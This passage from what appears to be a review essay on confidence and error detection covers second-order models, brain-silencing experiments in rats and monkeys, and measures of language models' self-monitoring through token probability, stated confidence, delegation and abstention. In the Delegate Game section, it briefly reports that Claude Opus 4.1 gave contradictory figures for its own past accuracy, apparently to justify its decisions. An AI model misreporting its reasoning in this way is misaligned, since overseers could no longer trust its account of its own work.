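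For example, suppose a stimulus is moving either left or right, with equal probability. Both samples average −1 for left and +1 for right, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.6. The observer goes left, but her second sample is +1, which favours right. Her confidence follows in three steps:

1. Taken alone, a second sample of +1 is e², or 7.4, times as probable if the stimulus is moving right as if it is moving left.
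2. Her own choice is evidence for left. Given the second sample, she would have gone left 40% of the time if the stimulus were moving left and 11% of the time if it were moving right. This makes left 3.8 times as likely as it would otherwise be.
3. Dividing 7.4 by 3.8 gives odds of about 1.9 to 1 in favour of right. Her confidence in having gone left is therefore 0.34.

She has detected a probable error. If she had gone to the right with the same second sample, her confidence would have been 0.92. When the second sample is exactly 0, which favours neither side, her confidence is still 0.69, because she can infer something about the first sample from her choice.

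With these values the observer is right 84% of the time. She detects about 30% of her errors, in the sense that her confidence in them is below one half, and gives equally low confidence to only 3% of her correct choices. If the correlation rises to 0.9, she detects about 13% of her errors, and if the two samples are identical she detects none. She therefore detects fewer errors when her confidence signal is more closely tied to the decision.

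AUROC2 hardly reflects this difference. It is 0.84 for the second-order observer with a correlation of 0.6 and 0.80 for the first-order observer, although only the second-order observer can conclude that she was wrong. Fleming and Daw also show that a noisier second sample lowers type 2 sensitivity, so a second-order observer can easily score worse than a first-order one. The functional definition would then rank the second-order observer lower, even though only she checks her decisions.

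### What error detection can and cannot establish

Confidence below one half rules out the first-order model only if the observer has two options and picks the one she thinks more probable. Someone who earns much more for a correct "right" than for a correct "left" may reasonably say "right" while believing that "left" is more likely. With more than two options, even the most probable one can easily have a probability below one half. In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025) had 60 people identify digits from eight alternatives and used a neural network to compare seven ways they might have formed their confidence. In such a task, a person could be only 30% sure of her answer and still think it the most likely of the eight.

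Even in a two-way choice, error detection does not require the second-order model. Fleming and Daw describe an intermediate, "postdecisional" model in which evidence keeps arriving after the choice and adds to the same total. In the left-or-right example, a first sample of −0.2 leads the observer to choose left. If a second, independent sample of +1.2 then arrives, the total favours right and her confidence in her original choice drops to 0.12. She has changed her mind only because she received more evidence about the world.

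The models differ about whether a person's own choice should affect her confidence. In the postdecisional model, the final total already includes the evidence behind the choice, so the choice adds no information. In the second-order model, the choice is useful information, so people who rate their confidence after choosing should separate right from wrong answers better than people who rate it before.

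Fleming and Daw found a published experiment with this result. People judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied earlier, and their confidence ratings tracked their accuracy better when they made the judgment before rating their confidence. Their confidence was also lower in that order, as the model predicts, but the difference was not significant. Nagamura, Onishi and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency*, cite several other comparisons with the same result and suggest that people use cues from their own movements. But people who rate their confidence after deciding have also had longer to think, which could improve their ratings under the postdecisional model.

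Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the action. Fleming and other colleagues applied a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that prepares movements while people made difficult visual judgements. People were less confident in their correct answers when the pulse favoured the movement they did not make, and more confident when it favoured the one they did, but their accuracy did not change. This is hard to explain if confidence depends only on the visual evidence, but it doesn't show that people reasoned about why they acted as they did.

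Error detection is most useful as a test of whether the confidence signal contains independent information. Suppose x_conf is only a noisy copy of x_act. An observer who knows she chose left also knows that the original evidence favoured left. Even if the copy strongly favours right, it adds no information about the stimulus, so left is still more likely to be correct. If she ignored her own choice, she might report 30% confidence in her answer, but more than half of those answers would be right. Experimenters can therefore test for independent information by checking whether people are usually wrong when they say they are.

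The rats show no clear sign of passing this test. Lak and colleagues found that accuracy ranged from about chance on the shortest waits to nearly perfect on the longest. Chance is the lowest accuracy the first-order model allows. If the rats had often detected their errors, they would have been wrong on most of the trials they abandoned soonest. People do detect their errors, and when they make one in a simple task, a characteristic electrical signal appears over the front of the brain at about the time of the response. Fleming and Daw cite evidence that the brain activity that distinguishes people's errors also varies with their confidence in correct answers, which suggests that error detection and confidence share a mechanism.

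Fleming and Daw treat first-order and postdecisional models as special cases of their second-order model. They accept that either may be adequate for a particular task, so they do not claim that all confidence is second-order. In data pooled from several studies of people, they find that the ratio of meta-d' to d' is often above 1, as expected when the second sample is more precise than the first. They acknowledge that other researchers had attributed such values to estimation error.

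### Silencing the confidence signal

If confidence and choice depend on partly different circuits, it should be possible to impair one without impairing the other. Lak and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the orbitofrontal cortex of four rats. On other days they injected salt water or gave no injection.

Silencing the region did not change how accurately the rats classified the odours or how long they waited on average. But they waited less after correct choices and more after errors, so the length of the wait was a less reliable guide to whether they had been right. A measure based on the area under the type 2 ROC curve fell in all four rats. A general loss of patience or motivation would have shortened every wait, so it doesn't explain the result.

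Five other rats provide a further check. The researchers had left them out of the main analysis because some of the injection tubes had missed their target. In three of these rats, the tubes lay outside the relevant part of the orbitofrontal cortex, and the drug affected neither accuracy nor waiting. In the other two, the drug also reached the piriform cortex, which processes smells, and the rats became worse at the task.

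A similar experiment tested memory in monkeys. In *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates* (2017), Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues showed two macaques a list of four pictures and then asked whether a test picture had been among them. The monkeys then bet on their answer. A high bet earned a large reward if the answer was right, and a low bet earned a small reward either way, according to the University of Tokyo's *Macaque brains judge confidence of own memory* (2017). The monkeys bet high more often after correct answers. They were slower when they were wrong, but their speed did not predict their bets, so they don't seem to have used it as a cue.

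Brain scans showed that a region in area 9 of the prefrontal cortex was more active before high bets about the first three pictures in the list, while a region in area 6 was more active before high bets about the last picture. The researchers then silenced each region with muscimol in nine sessions. Silencing the region in area 9 made bets about the earlier pictures less accurate, and silencing the one in area 6 did the same for bets about the last picture. Neither significantly changed how well the monkeys recognised the pictures, and injections of salt water had no effect on the bets.

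Because the drug affected bets about different memories depending on the area it targeted, it cannot simply have made the monkeys careless or unwilling to gamble. Other experiments do not rule out such explanations. In one, researchers silenced part of the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain, and monkeys declined more trials although their perception was intact. Fleming and Daw read this as a possible loss of confidence, but Lak and colleagues had pointed out in 2014 that the monkeys may just have become less attentive or less willing to take risks.

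In *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019) studied permanent damage instead. Three monkeys had lesions in an upper part of the prefrontal cortex, including the side of area 9, three had lesions in the orbitofrontal cortex, and seven had none. All of them had to remember where a cross had appeared on a screen. Neither kind of lesion impaired memory for the position. When the choices were closely spaced, the upper lesions weakened the link between confidence and accuracy but the orbitofrontal lesions did not, which seems to conflict with the rat result.

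However, Kwok and colleagues had no bets or waiting times, so they counted fast answers as confident and slow ones as doubtful. This is a questionable substitute, because Miyamoto's monkeys did not bet according to their speed. The lesions may have changed how speed relates to accuracy without affecting anything the monkeys would have used to judge an answer. The functional definition allows speed as a measure if it reflects an internal signal, but that is a reason to doubt that the definition captures what Kwok and colleagues call introspection.

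### Separable but perhaps not independent

The injections give good evidence that the brain can lose some of its ability to act on confidence without getting worse at the task. They don't show that confidence comes from a separate evaluation. A single circuit might compute both the choice and its reliability, then pass the reliability estimate to an area that controls waiting or betting. Silencing that area would leave the choice intact. Lak and colleagues think this is the likelier explanation of their result, with the orbitofrontal cortex receiving confidence signals from the areas that make the perceptual decision.

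If they are right, the silenced rats raise the same problem for the functional definition as the pigeons that seemed to have a useful memory signal but not to use it. The rats could no longer adjust their waiting properly, but in the circuits that made the decision, the distance of the evidence from the boundary would still separate their right choices from their wrong ones.

Other experiments suggest that confidence does arise as part of making the decision. Electrical stimulation of monkeys' sensory neurons shifts both their choices and their confidence. Neurons in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gradually become more active as a monkey decides which way a cloud of dots is moving. Their activity also carries information about how likely the choice is to be right.

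Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, recorded from many of these parietal neurons at once. Shortly before a monkey reported its choice, the neurons associated with the chosen direction already carried information about whether the choice was correct. This surprised the researchers because, in the usual model, a monkey commits to a choice when activity reaches a threshold, so one might expect the activity at that moment to look the same whether the monkey is right or wrong. They also show that this information could produce the patterns of confidence seen in people. But the fact that researchers can read accuracy from the neurons does not establish that the monkey uses them to judge its choice.

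The evidence therefore fits a mixture of the two models, in which the decision provides an early estimate of confidence that later processing can revise. A language model's confidence could likewise come with the answer or be worked out afterwards.

### Evaluating a decision without representing a mind

Fleming and Daw equate second-order confidence with judging another person's performance. They first present their model with two people, one who does the task and another who also sees the stimulus and rates the first person's choice. This could suggest that anyone who detects her own errors is applying a theory of mind to herself, and Fleming and Daw propose that the brain networks involved in theory of mind may contribute.

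The mathematics gives some support for this. To calculate her confidence, the observer considers the possible values of x_act, a state of her own decision system, and asks which would have led to her choice. A brain that carried out this step explicitly would have a representation of another internal state, which would be a metarepresentation.

But the second-order model specifies what an ideal observer should conclude, and Fleming and Daw leave open how a brain reaches that conclusion. In a two-way choice, the conclusion depends only on the second sample and the action, so a rat could learn from experience how long to wait for each combination. If it went to the port for odour B and then smelled odour A strongly, it would learn to leave quickly. It could match the model perfectly without ever estimating what had made it choose.

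For a related reason, it is unclear whether the rats' orbitofrontal signal represents how likely a choice is to be correct or just how likely water is to arrive. Masset, Ott and colleagues, in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, argue that a confidence signal can support metacognition only if it is abstract, meaning that it arises whatever the source of the information and guides more than one kind of behaviour. They conclude that orbitofrontal confidence signals meet both conditions. The signals are therefore unlikely to be about a particular smell. But an expectation of reward would be equally general, since a rat can expect water after judging a smell or a sound.

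An experimenter could try to separate expected reward from correctness by giving water after only some correct choices, with a tone indicating in advance how likely a correct choice is to bring water on that trial. A signal for expected reward should weaken when the tone indicates a lower chance of water, while a signal for correctness should stay the same. But even a signal that stayed the same might represent only whether the port the rat chose matches the odour it smelled, and neither the port nor the odour is a mental state.

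## Answer probability as a confidence signal in language models

To measure a rat's confidence, researchers have to record from its neurons or time how long it waits. A language model produces a possible confidence signal whenever it answers a question. It writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and before writing each one, it computes a probability for every possible token. An answer made of high-probability tokens may be more likely to be right.

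In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could judge the correctness of their own answers rather well and could learn to predict whether they knew an answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites later work showing that training GPT-4 with human feedback made its answer probabilities less well calibrated. But worse calibration doesn't necessarily mean worse discrimination between right and wrong answers, and the functional definition requires only discrimination.

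### Scoring answers by their probability

Cacioli applies the definition directly by giving each answer a length-normalised log-probability. For an answer of L tokens,

score = (1/L) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L]

where each p is the probability the model gave to that token after reading the question and the tokens before it. Suppose an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. The average of their logarithms is −0.51. An answer of four tokens with probabilities of 0.6 each gets the same score. Multiplying the probabilities instead would give 0.36 for the short answer and 0.13 for the long one, so longer answers would look less certain just because they were longer.

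The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on wording as well as on facts. A model that puts nearly all its probability on the city of New York may divide it among "New York", "New York City" and "NYC", so each gets a lower probability than a name with only one common form would.

Cacioli tested four models from 2024, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model): Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Base, which was not trained to follow instructions. Each model answered 5,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA collection and 3,000 from the Natural Questions collection at each of seven temperatures, giving 224,000 answers in all. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. At a temperature of 1, the model picks tokens as often as their probabilities imply. At lower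 temperatures, it picks the most probable tokens more often.

On TriviaQA at a temperature of 1, AUROC2 ranged from 0.760 for Gemma-2 to 0.847 for the base version of Llama 3. Cacioli also asks how much the score reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right:

share of information = I(correctness; score) / H(correctness)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing the score. It is 1 bit if half the answers are right and 0.88 bits if 70% are. I is the mutual information, the average amount by which the score reduces that uncertainty. The ratio I/H is 0 if the score is useless and approaches 1 if the score fully determines whether an answer is right. To calculate it, Cacioli sorts the scores into eight bins and subtracts the information that appears by chance when he shuffles the scores.

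The highest ratio among the four models was 1.98 times the lowest. The ratio and AUROC2 put the models in the same order, although the difference in ratio sounds bigger. Subject matter made even more difference for Gemma-2, whose ratio was 0.079 for science and technology and 0.275 for pop culture. Science and technology was the weakest subject for all four models, so a single figure for how well a model monitors itself depends heavily on the questions.

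Raising the temperature made every model less accurate, but the share of information changed by less than 0.03 between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0 in three of the four models. In the fourth, Llama-3-8B-Base, the scores became more informative as accuracy fell. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, had earlier analysed the answers of three of these models and found that the area under the curve rose by 0.07 to 0.15 in each as the temperature went from 0.1 to 2.0. He attributes the rise to the scores spreading out at high temperatures, not to any improvement in the models' knowledge.

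Keeping only the highest-scoring half of the answers raised accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3-8B-Base, from 58.4% to 82.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma-2. Of the three, Gemma-2 started with the highest accuracy but gained the least, which is consistent with its low AUROC2.

These results can arise without any process that examines the answer. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 as the capital of Australia and "Sydney" 0.3, then at a temperature of 1 it will write "Canberra" about seven times in ten. Every right answer will have a higher score than every wrong one, although the model has only sampled from its own probabilities. If it had favoured "Sydney", its wrong answers would have had the higher scores. This is an unusually literal first-order account, because the model samples its words from the same probabilities that make up the confidence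 signal.

### Why meta-d' does not work for open questions

Cacioli first measured efficiency with the ratio of meta-d' to d', but he dropped the ratio in a later version. Both quantities require a choice between two kinds of stimulus, and an open question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" doesn't involve one. A researcher can still calculate them by treating right and wrong answers as the two stimuli and high confidence as the response "right". But d' and meta-d' then both come from the same table of confidence against correctness.

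Suppose that scores for right and wrong answers follow normal curves with equal spread, and that right answers average one standard deviation higher. With a cut-off midway between the averages, 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones count as confident, which gives a d' of 1. With a cut-off one standard deviation higher, the figures are 31% and 7%, and d' is again 1. Since every cut-off gives the same value, meta-d' is also 1, and so is the ratio. If right answers averaged only a tenth of a standard deviation higher, d' and meta-d' would both be 0.1. The ratio would still be 1, which indicates perfect efficiency, even though the signal would be nearly useless.

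The forced ratio differs from 1 only when the scores violate these assumptions, for example when scores vary more for right answers than for wrong ones. In Cacioli's data, ranking by the ratio closely matched ranking by this difference in variability.

The same problem affects *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026). Dai and Wang asked six language models to state their confidence in their answers to multiple-choice and mathematical questions. They calculated both d' and meta-d' from the shares of right and wrong answers whose confidence exceeded a threshold. The resulting meta-d'/d' ratios, from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2, therefore don't measure efficiency in the usual sense. This weakens their recommendation to ask models for confidence on a scale of 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, which is based on those ratios.

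The correction is still useful where it applies, as in the two-choice tasks of Servajean and Servajean. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had an AUROC2 of 0.80 when it classified sentences as positive or negative, while Mistral-Medium-2508 had 0.67 when it classified sentences as coming from speech or writing. But the ratio of meta-d' to d' was 0.69 for DeepSeek and 0.77 for Mistral, so Mistral made better use of the evidence it had, and its AUROC2 was lower because its task was harder. Cacioli's share of information cannot make this correction because it accounts for how often a model is right but not for how hard its errors are to detect.

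### What better scoring overturned

To calculate any of these measures, a researcher must know which answers are right. Cacioli used a program that compared each answer with a list of accepted ones. In his earlier study, a human check of 1,200 judgements found that the program had missed 30.1% of the matches, often because the list was incomplete or the answer was wordy. Cacioli argued that the missed matches affected all conditions equally and left their order unchanged.

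That turned out to be wrong for comparisons between models. An early July 2026 version of the later paper reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its scores were. This held without exception across the four models, with Mistral the least accurate and most informative. Cacioli has withdrawn the claim, after improving the scoring and finding that the old program had penalised the wordiest model. With the corrected labels, the rank correlation between accuracy and information is −0.80 on TriviaQA, which means little with four models, and zero on Natural Questions.

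Mistral's figures changed most. The early version gave the share of information for four subjects, and Mistral's share fell by more than a third in each, while no other model's changed by more than 0.03. The right answers that the program had rejected must have tended to have low scores, as real errors do. Mistral's signal had therefore partly predicted whether the program would recognise an answer, which looked like an ability to detect its own errors.

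The way scores are grouped may also affect the area under the curve. For Mistral's TriviaQA answers at a temperature of 1, the earlier study reports an area of 0.713, while the early July version of the later paper reports 0.855 for the same answers. The first analysis used 20 bins of equal width, and the second used eight bins with roughly equal numbers of answers. If many scores fell into a few of the equal-width bins, the many resulting ties would have lowered the area.

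The corrected labels still contain errors. In a further check of 630 responses from seven models, people judged that 18.4% of the answers the new program rejected were right, and this rate was 2.4 times as high for one model as for another. Cacioli warns against relying on small differences between models. The overall finding that the scores separate right from wrong answers is more reliable, because it holds for every model on both sets of questions and remained after the labels were corrected.

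He also acknowledges that all four models are small, that he ran them in compressed form, and that nobody knows whether the results generalise to leading models, many of which do not reveal their token probabilities. He describes the parallel with human metacognition as functional, not mechanistic.

### Is a difficulty cue a form of monitoring?

Suppose a model answers 50 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 50 hard ones with 50% accuracy, and an internal signal distinguishes only easy questions from hard ones. Easy questions account for 45 of the model's 70 right answers but only 5 of its 30 errors. The signal's AUROC2 is therefore 0.74 overall but 0.5 within each group, just like that of the imaginary timer in the monkey's memory test.

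The cue also scores well on Cacioli's other measures. It provides 17% of the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. Keeping only the easy half of the answers raises accuracy from 70% to 90%, a bigger gain than Gemma-2's. None of these measures can distinguish a model that detects its own errors from one that recognises hard questions.

The functional definition counts the difficulty cue as monitoring. This is defensible because the cue helps a user decide which answers to check, and people also judge their chances partly by how hard a question looks. But, like the timer, the cue involves no privileged access, because anyone who could recognise hard questions would predict the model's errors equally well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* draws the same distinction, noting that judging by difficulty can make a model's responses more reliable without giving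 it access to its own knowledge.

Answer probability can reflect more than a question's difficulty. In the Canberra example, it separates right from wrong answers to a single question, which a difficulty cue can never do. Cacioli's overall scores do not show how much of the separation is of this kind. Each model answered every question seven times, so his data might allow a comparison of right and wrong answers to the same question, after adjusting for the different temperatures. Another test is whether a model's scores predict its own errors better than they predict another model's errors. If the scores reflected only general difficulty, they would predict its own errors no better, provided that both models found the same questions hard.

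*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), which tests whether embodied agents such as robots can assess their own performance, makes roughly this comparison. It reports one AUROC pooled over all of a model's judgements and another calculated within each attempt at a task, then averaged over attempts. The pooled AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.93 across eight models and several kinds of judgement. The within-attempt AUROC removes the effect of some attempts being harder than others, although some moments in an attempt may still be harder to judge than others.

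Comparing a model's confidence before and after it answers can also help test whether that confidence reflects more than how hard the question looks. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence on mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, before it solved them and 0.79 afterwards. If the later confidence had depended only on how hard the question looked, the earlier rating should have been just as good. The model might still have judged difficulty from the length of its own working, much as a monkey might use its own slowness. The gain was modest for factual questions, which involve less working. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes another study in which long reasoning improved models' performance but made their self-assessment worse.

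*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* addresses the related worry that a model may call a question answerable because its subject seems familiar. The researchers taught a model invented facts, then trained it on ordinary trivia to judge its own knowledge. It also became better at judging whether it knew the invented facts, although it had not been trained to judge those. Because the facts were invented, the model could not have relied on how well known they were. This is better evidence that the model has access to its own knowledge than a high score on mixed trivia questions.

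A model might not use a signal even if the signal passed all these tests. In Cacioli's experiment, the model always gives an answer, and the researcher reads the probabilities and discards the low-scoring half of the answers. The probabilities affect which words the model writes, but the model does not use their average to decide whether to answer. A model that itself declined the low-scoring questions would be more like the monkeys that skip trials.

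### Stated confidence in newer models

When a company does not reveal token probabilities, researchers can ask the model how confident it is. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares token probability with stated confidence on the same 554 decisions by GPT-4.1 (2025). Their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.644 for token probability and 0.648 for stated confidence. GPT-4.1 was right on 53% of the decisions, and its average confidence was 55% by its own statements but 97% by token probability. Under the functional definition, which ignores calibration, the two signals are about equally good.

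A drawback of stated confidence is that models use few values. Dai and Wang found that each model's three favourite numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro said 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. They report AUROCs from 0.74 for Qwen3-30B to 0.88 for GPT-5.2, with 0.79 for Gemini. The Gemini figures are hard to reconcile. Its accuracy on all questions was 78%, so an answer with a confidence of 100 was hardly more likely to be right than its other answers. With so many ties at the top of the scale, its AUROC could not be much above 0.57, even if its other ratings separated right from wrong answers perfectly. These figures are all averages over three sets of questions, but averaging is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.57 and 0.79.

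*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* collects a yes-or-no judgement about each trivia question in a separate conversation from the one in which the model answers it. Applying the formula for d' to these judgements gives 0.94 for GPT-5.2, 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash. If the underlying confidence followed normal curves with equal spread, these values would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.75, 0.75 and 0.68. Gemini's judgements nevertheless matched its performance most often, on 91% of questions. It answered 93% of the questions correctly and said yes to 96%. If it had said yes every time, its judgements would have matched slightly more often, on 93% of questions.

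Some of the most recent results come from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarthRecord*, who tested twelve models in November 2026. The models analysed up to four decades of satellite data to answer questions about changes in forests, water, towns and other features of the land, and stated a confidence with each answer. The results for eleven of them were:

| Model | Accuracy in a single run | AUROC of stated confidence |
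|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.8% | 0.79 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 88.6% | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.9% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 83.9% | 0.79 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8% | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 80.7% | 0.75 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 78.2% | 0.85 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68.7% | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62.1% | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 31.1% | 0.63 |

The leading models' confidence is clearly informative, but it does not separate right from wrong answers much better than token probability did for Cacioli's small models on trivia. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Accuracy and discrimination are only loosely related. GPT-6.1 Terra has the highest AUROC in the table but is less accurate than seven other models, while the three least accurate models all have fairly low AUROCs. By contrast, in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, the most accurate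 of 20 models tended to be the least sensitive to their own errors.

Question difficulty could account for much of the leading models' success at separating right from wrong answers. The six best models answered 92.0% of questions correctly when they could calculate the answer from values in the data, but only 61.1% when they had to map the change from images. A question counted as correct only if the model got it right in all three runs. On the 176 questions of these two types, a signal based only on whether a question needed mapping would have an AUROC of about 0.72. The six models' AUROCs on all the questions range from 0.76 to 0.85. Zhang and colleagues were not studying metacognition, so they had no reason to separate the effect of difficulty from self-knowledge, but the comparison shows that an AUROC of 0.76 may be little evidence of self-knowledge.

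Type 2 sensitivity also can't be used to decide which of two models to believe. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a test in which models had to work out the ages of the people who wrote three answers. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, while GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 25% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. Someone who trusted the more confident model would usually have chosen the worse one. This could happen even if both models had perfect AUROC2 scores, because each score is based only on comparisons among one model's own answers.

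### Too few errors to measure

As models improve, they make fewer of the errors that researchers need to measure discrimination. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports AUROC2 for several OpenAI models on 108 medical questions. GPT-5 scored 0.92, GPT-4.1-nano 0.87 and GPT-4.1-mini 0.79. GPT-4.1-mini was the most accurate of the three, with four errors (96.3% accuracy), while the other two made six each. With so few errors, a single one with unusually high or low confidence could change the order of these scores. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC2 is undefined.

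*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) has the same difficulty with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which answered nearly all of one set of specialist examination questions correctly. A reviewer who checked every GPT-6 Luna answer with a probability below 0.90 would have found three errors among 37 answers in Spanish and four among 45 in English.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports enough errors by Claude Fable 5 for a rough estimate of its AUROC2. In one condition, the model was right on 92 of the 97 answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, and on 13 of the 20 it gave with 80% to 89% confidence. With its six less confident answers included, these bands give an AUROC2 of about 0.72, based on 13 errors. GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in almost every answer, so the same bands would show very little about its discrimination.

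GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on the medical questions, so its score there is undefined. This is awkward for the functional definition if monitoring means that a signal actually separates a system's right answers from its errors, because GPT-5.5 would then not count as monitoring itself on those questions. A defender could say that a system monitors itself if its signal would separate right from wrong answers on harder questions. The definition would then have to specify which questions count, since the signal might work on some hard questions and not on others, as Gemma-2's did with pop culture and science.

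## Language models that delegate or abstain when unsure

Cacioli's models had to answer every question. Other researchers have given artificial systems the option to decline, as the animals had, to test whether the systems withhold doubtful answers.

In *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025) gave a version of the animal task to reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards and penalties, and to vision-language models, which process pictures as well as text. The systems had to distinguish two stimuli that could be very similar. They gained by being right, lost by being wrong, and could decline to choose. The researchers measured how often the systems declined as the similarity of the stimuli varied, and found limited evidence that the systems monitored their uncertainty.

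Even a clear success would have been hard to interpret. A reinforcement-learning agent learns which responses are rewarded for which stimuli, so if it declined the most similar pairs, the associative account of the rats' behaviour would explain its behaviour too. As in the monkeys' density task, a system could also be judging the stimuli instead of its own uncertainty.

### The Delegate Game

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), a model declines a question by passing it to a simulated teammate. Each model first took a baseline test of all the questions, then saw a record of how often the teammate had been right on 50 questions. For each new question, it could answer or delegate, and its goal was to get as many right answers as possible for the team.

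A model should delegate whenever its chance of being right is lower than the teammate's. Suppose the model is right on 90% of the questions in one half of a test and 30% in the other, while the teammate is right on 60% in both. Either alone would score 60%, but the team scores 75% if the model answers the first half and delegates the second.

The model could do this based on how hard a question looks, so Ackerman controlled for visible difficulty. The questions were graduate-level science problems and obscure facts, in both multiple-choice and short-answer form. The controls included the question's subject, answer type, length, share of non-letter characters and, for the science questions, human difficulty ratings. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

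Ackerman then calculated the partial correlation between being right in the baseline test and choosing to answer in the game, which is the correlation that remains after removing the part of each variable that the controls can predict. Among 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025, the highest correlation was 0.3, so baseline accuracy accounted for about 9% of the remaining variation in that model's choices.

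Accuracy is a poor substitute for confidence, since a model can be confident and wrong. For multiple-choice questions, Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the model's answer probabilities in the baseline test:

H = −[p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄]

Entropy is 2 bits when all four options have a probability of 0.25, and 0.24 bits when one option has 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each. The partial correlation between entropy and the choice to delegate reached nearly 0.5 in the best model.

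The correlation with accuracy can be high only if a model has a signal that predicts its errors and acts on that signal, whereas the correlation with entropy can be high even if the signal predicts errors poorly. In the baseline test, the signal sometimes did predict them poorly, with the AUROC2 of the models' answer probabilities ranging from about 0.5 to 0.75. The functional definition depends only on AUROC2, so, as with the pigeons, it ignores whether a model uses its signal.

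Newer models generally did better, but few showed the effect on all four sets of questions. The non-reasoning version of GPT-5 (2025) did poorly, perhaps because it delegated so little. OpenAI's models tended to answer too often, and some models delegated too little even when their teammate had a perfect record. Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) also did poorly. When the instructions let it explain its decisions, it gave its accuracy on the earlier questions as 22% in one explanation and 64% in another, apparently to fit the decision it was about to make.

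Visible difficulty often influenced delegation as much as entropy did, and models often used it wrongly. Several delegated more when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) raised the team's accuracy above its better player's, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones. Because team accuracy isn't adjusted for visible difficulty, some of that gain may have come from the model's use of it.

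Delegation could also result from what Hampton calls response competition. A model in the Delegate Game produces either an answer or a letter that means "delegate". If no answer is strongly probable, the letter may be the most probable output even if nothing in the model has assessed the answers. Ackerman tested some of the more successful models on a version in which they first produced only the decision to answer or delegate, and saw the question again if they chose to answer. Their decisions generally still followed entropy, but less closely. Competition may therefore explain part of the original effect, although the awkward instructions may also have confused the models.

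### Abstention by GPT-4o

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence of GPT-4o (2024) before giving it the option to abstain. The model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and got 63.7% right. Its confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen option, rescaled to roughly match how often it was right.

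In the second phase, GPT-4o saw the same questions with a fifth option, abstaining. It abstained on 56.6% of them, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its confidence in the first phase predicted its abstentions much better than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily relevant text could be found on Wikipedia. With confidence C as the only predictor, the fitted curve is

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.75 − 4.87C))

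GPT-4o abstains 69% of the time at a confidence of 0.4 and 16% at 0.9. Using a statistical model that also includes difficulty, Kumaran and colleagues report that GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 0.77. The curve above puts that point at 0.56. The two figures are hard to reconcile because difficulty added very little to the prediction, but in both analyses abstention falls as confidence rises.

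Although confidence predicted abstention, abstaining was not a good way to avoid errors. GPT-4o correctly answered 637 of the questions it attempted, or 69.1%. If it would also have got those 637 right without the option to abstain, then it would have got 337 of the questions it skipped right and 229 wrong, an accuracy of about 60%. If answering is treated as high confidence and abstaining as low confidence, the AUROC2 is only 0.55.

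Response competition could explain this phase too. GPT-4o had to produce a number from 1 to 5, and it picked the most probable one. If its tendency to choose 5, the option to abstain, is roughly constant, it will abstain whenever no answer is strong, much as the associative simulation of the rats' task produced declining. Kumaran and colleagues accept that this phase, taken alone, fits an account in which abstention depends on signals closely tied to producing the answer.

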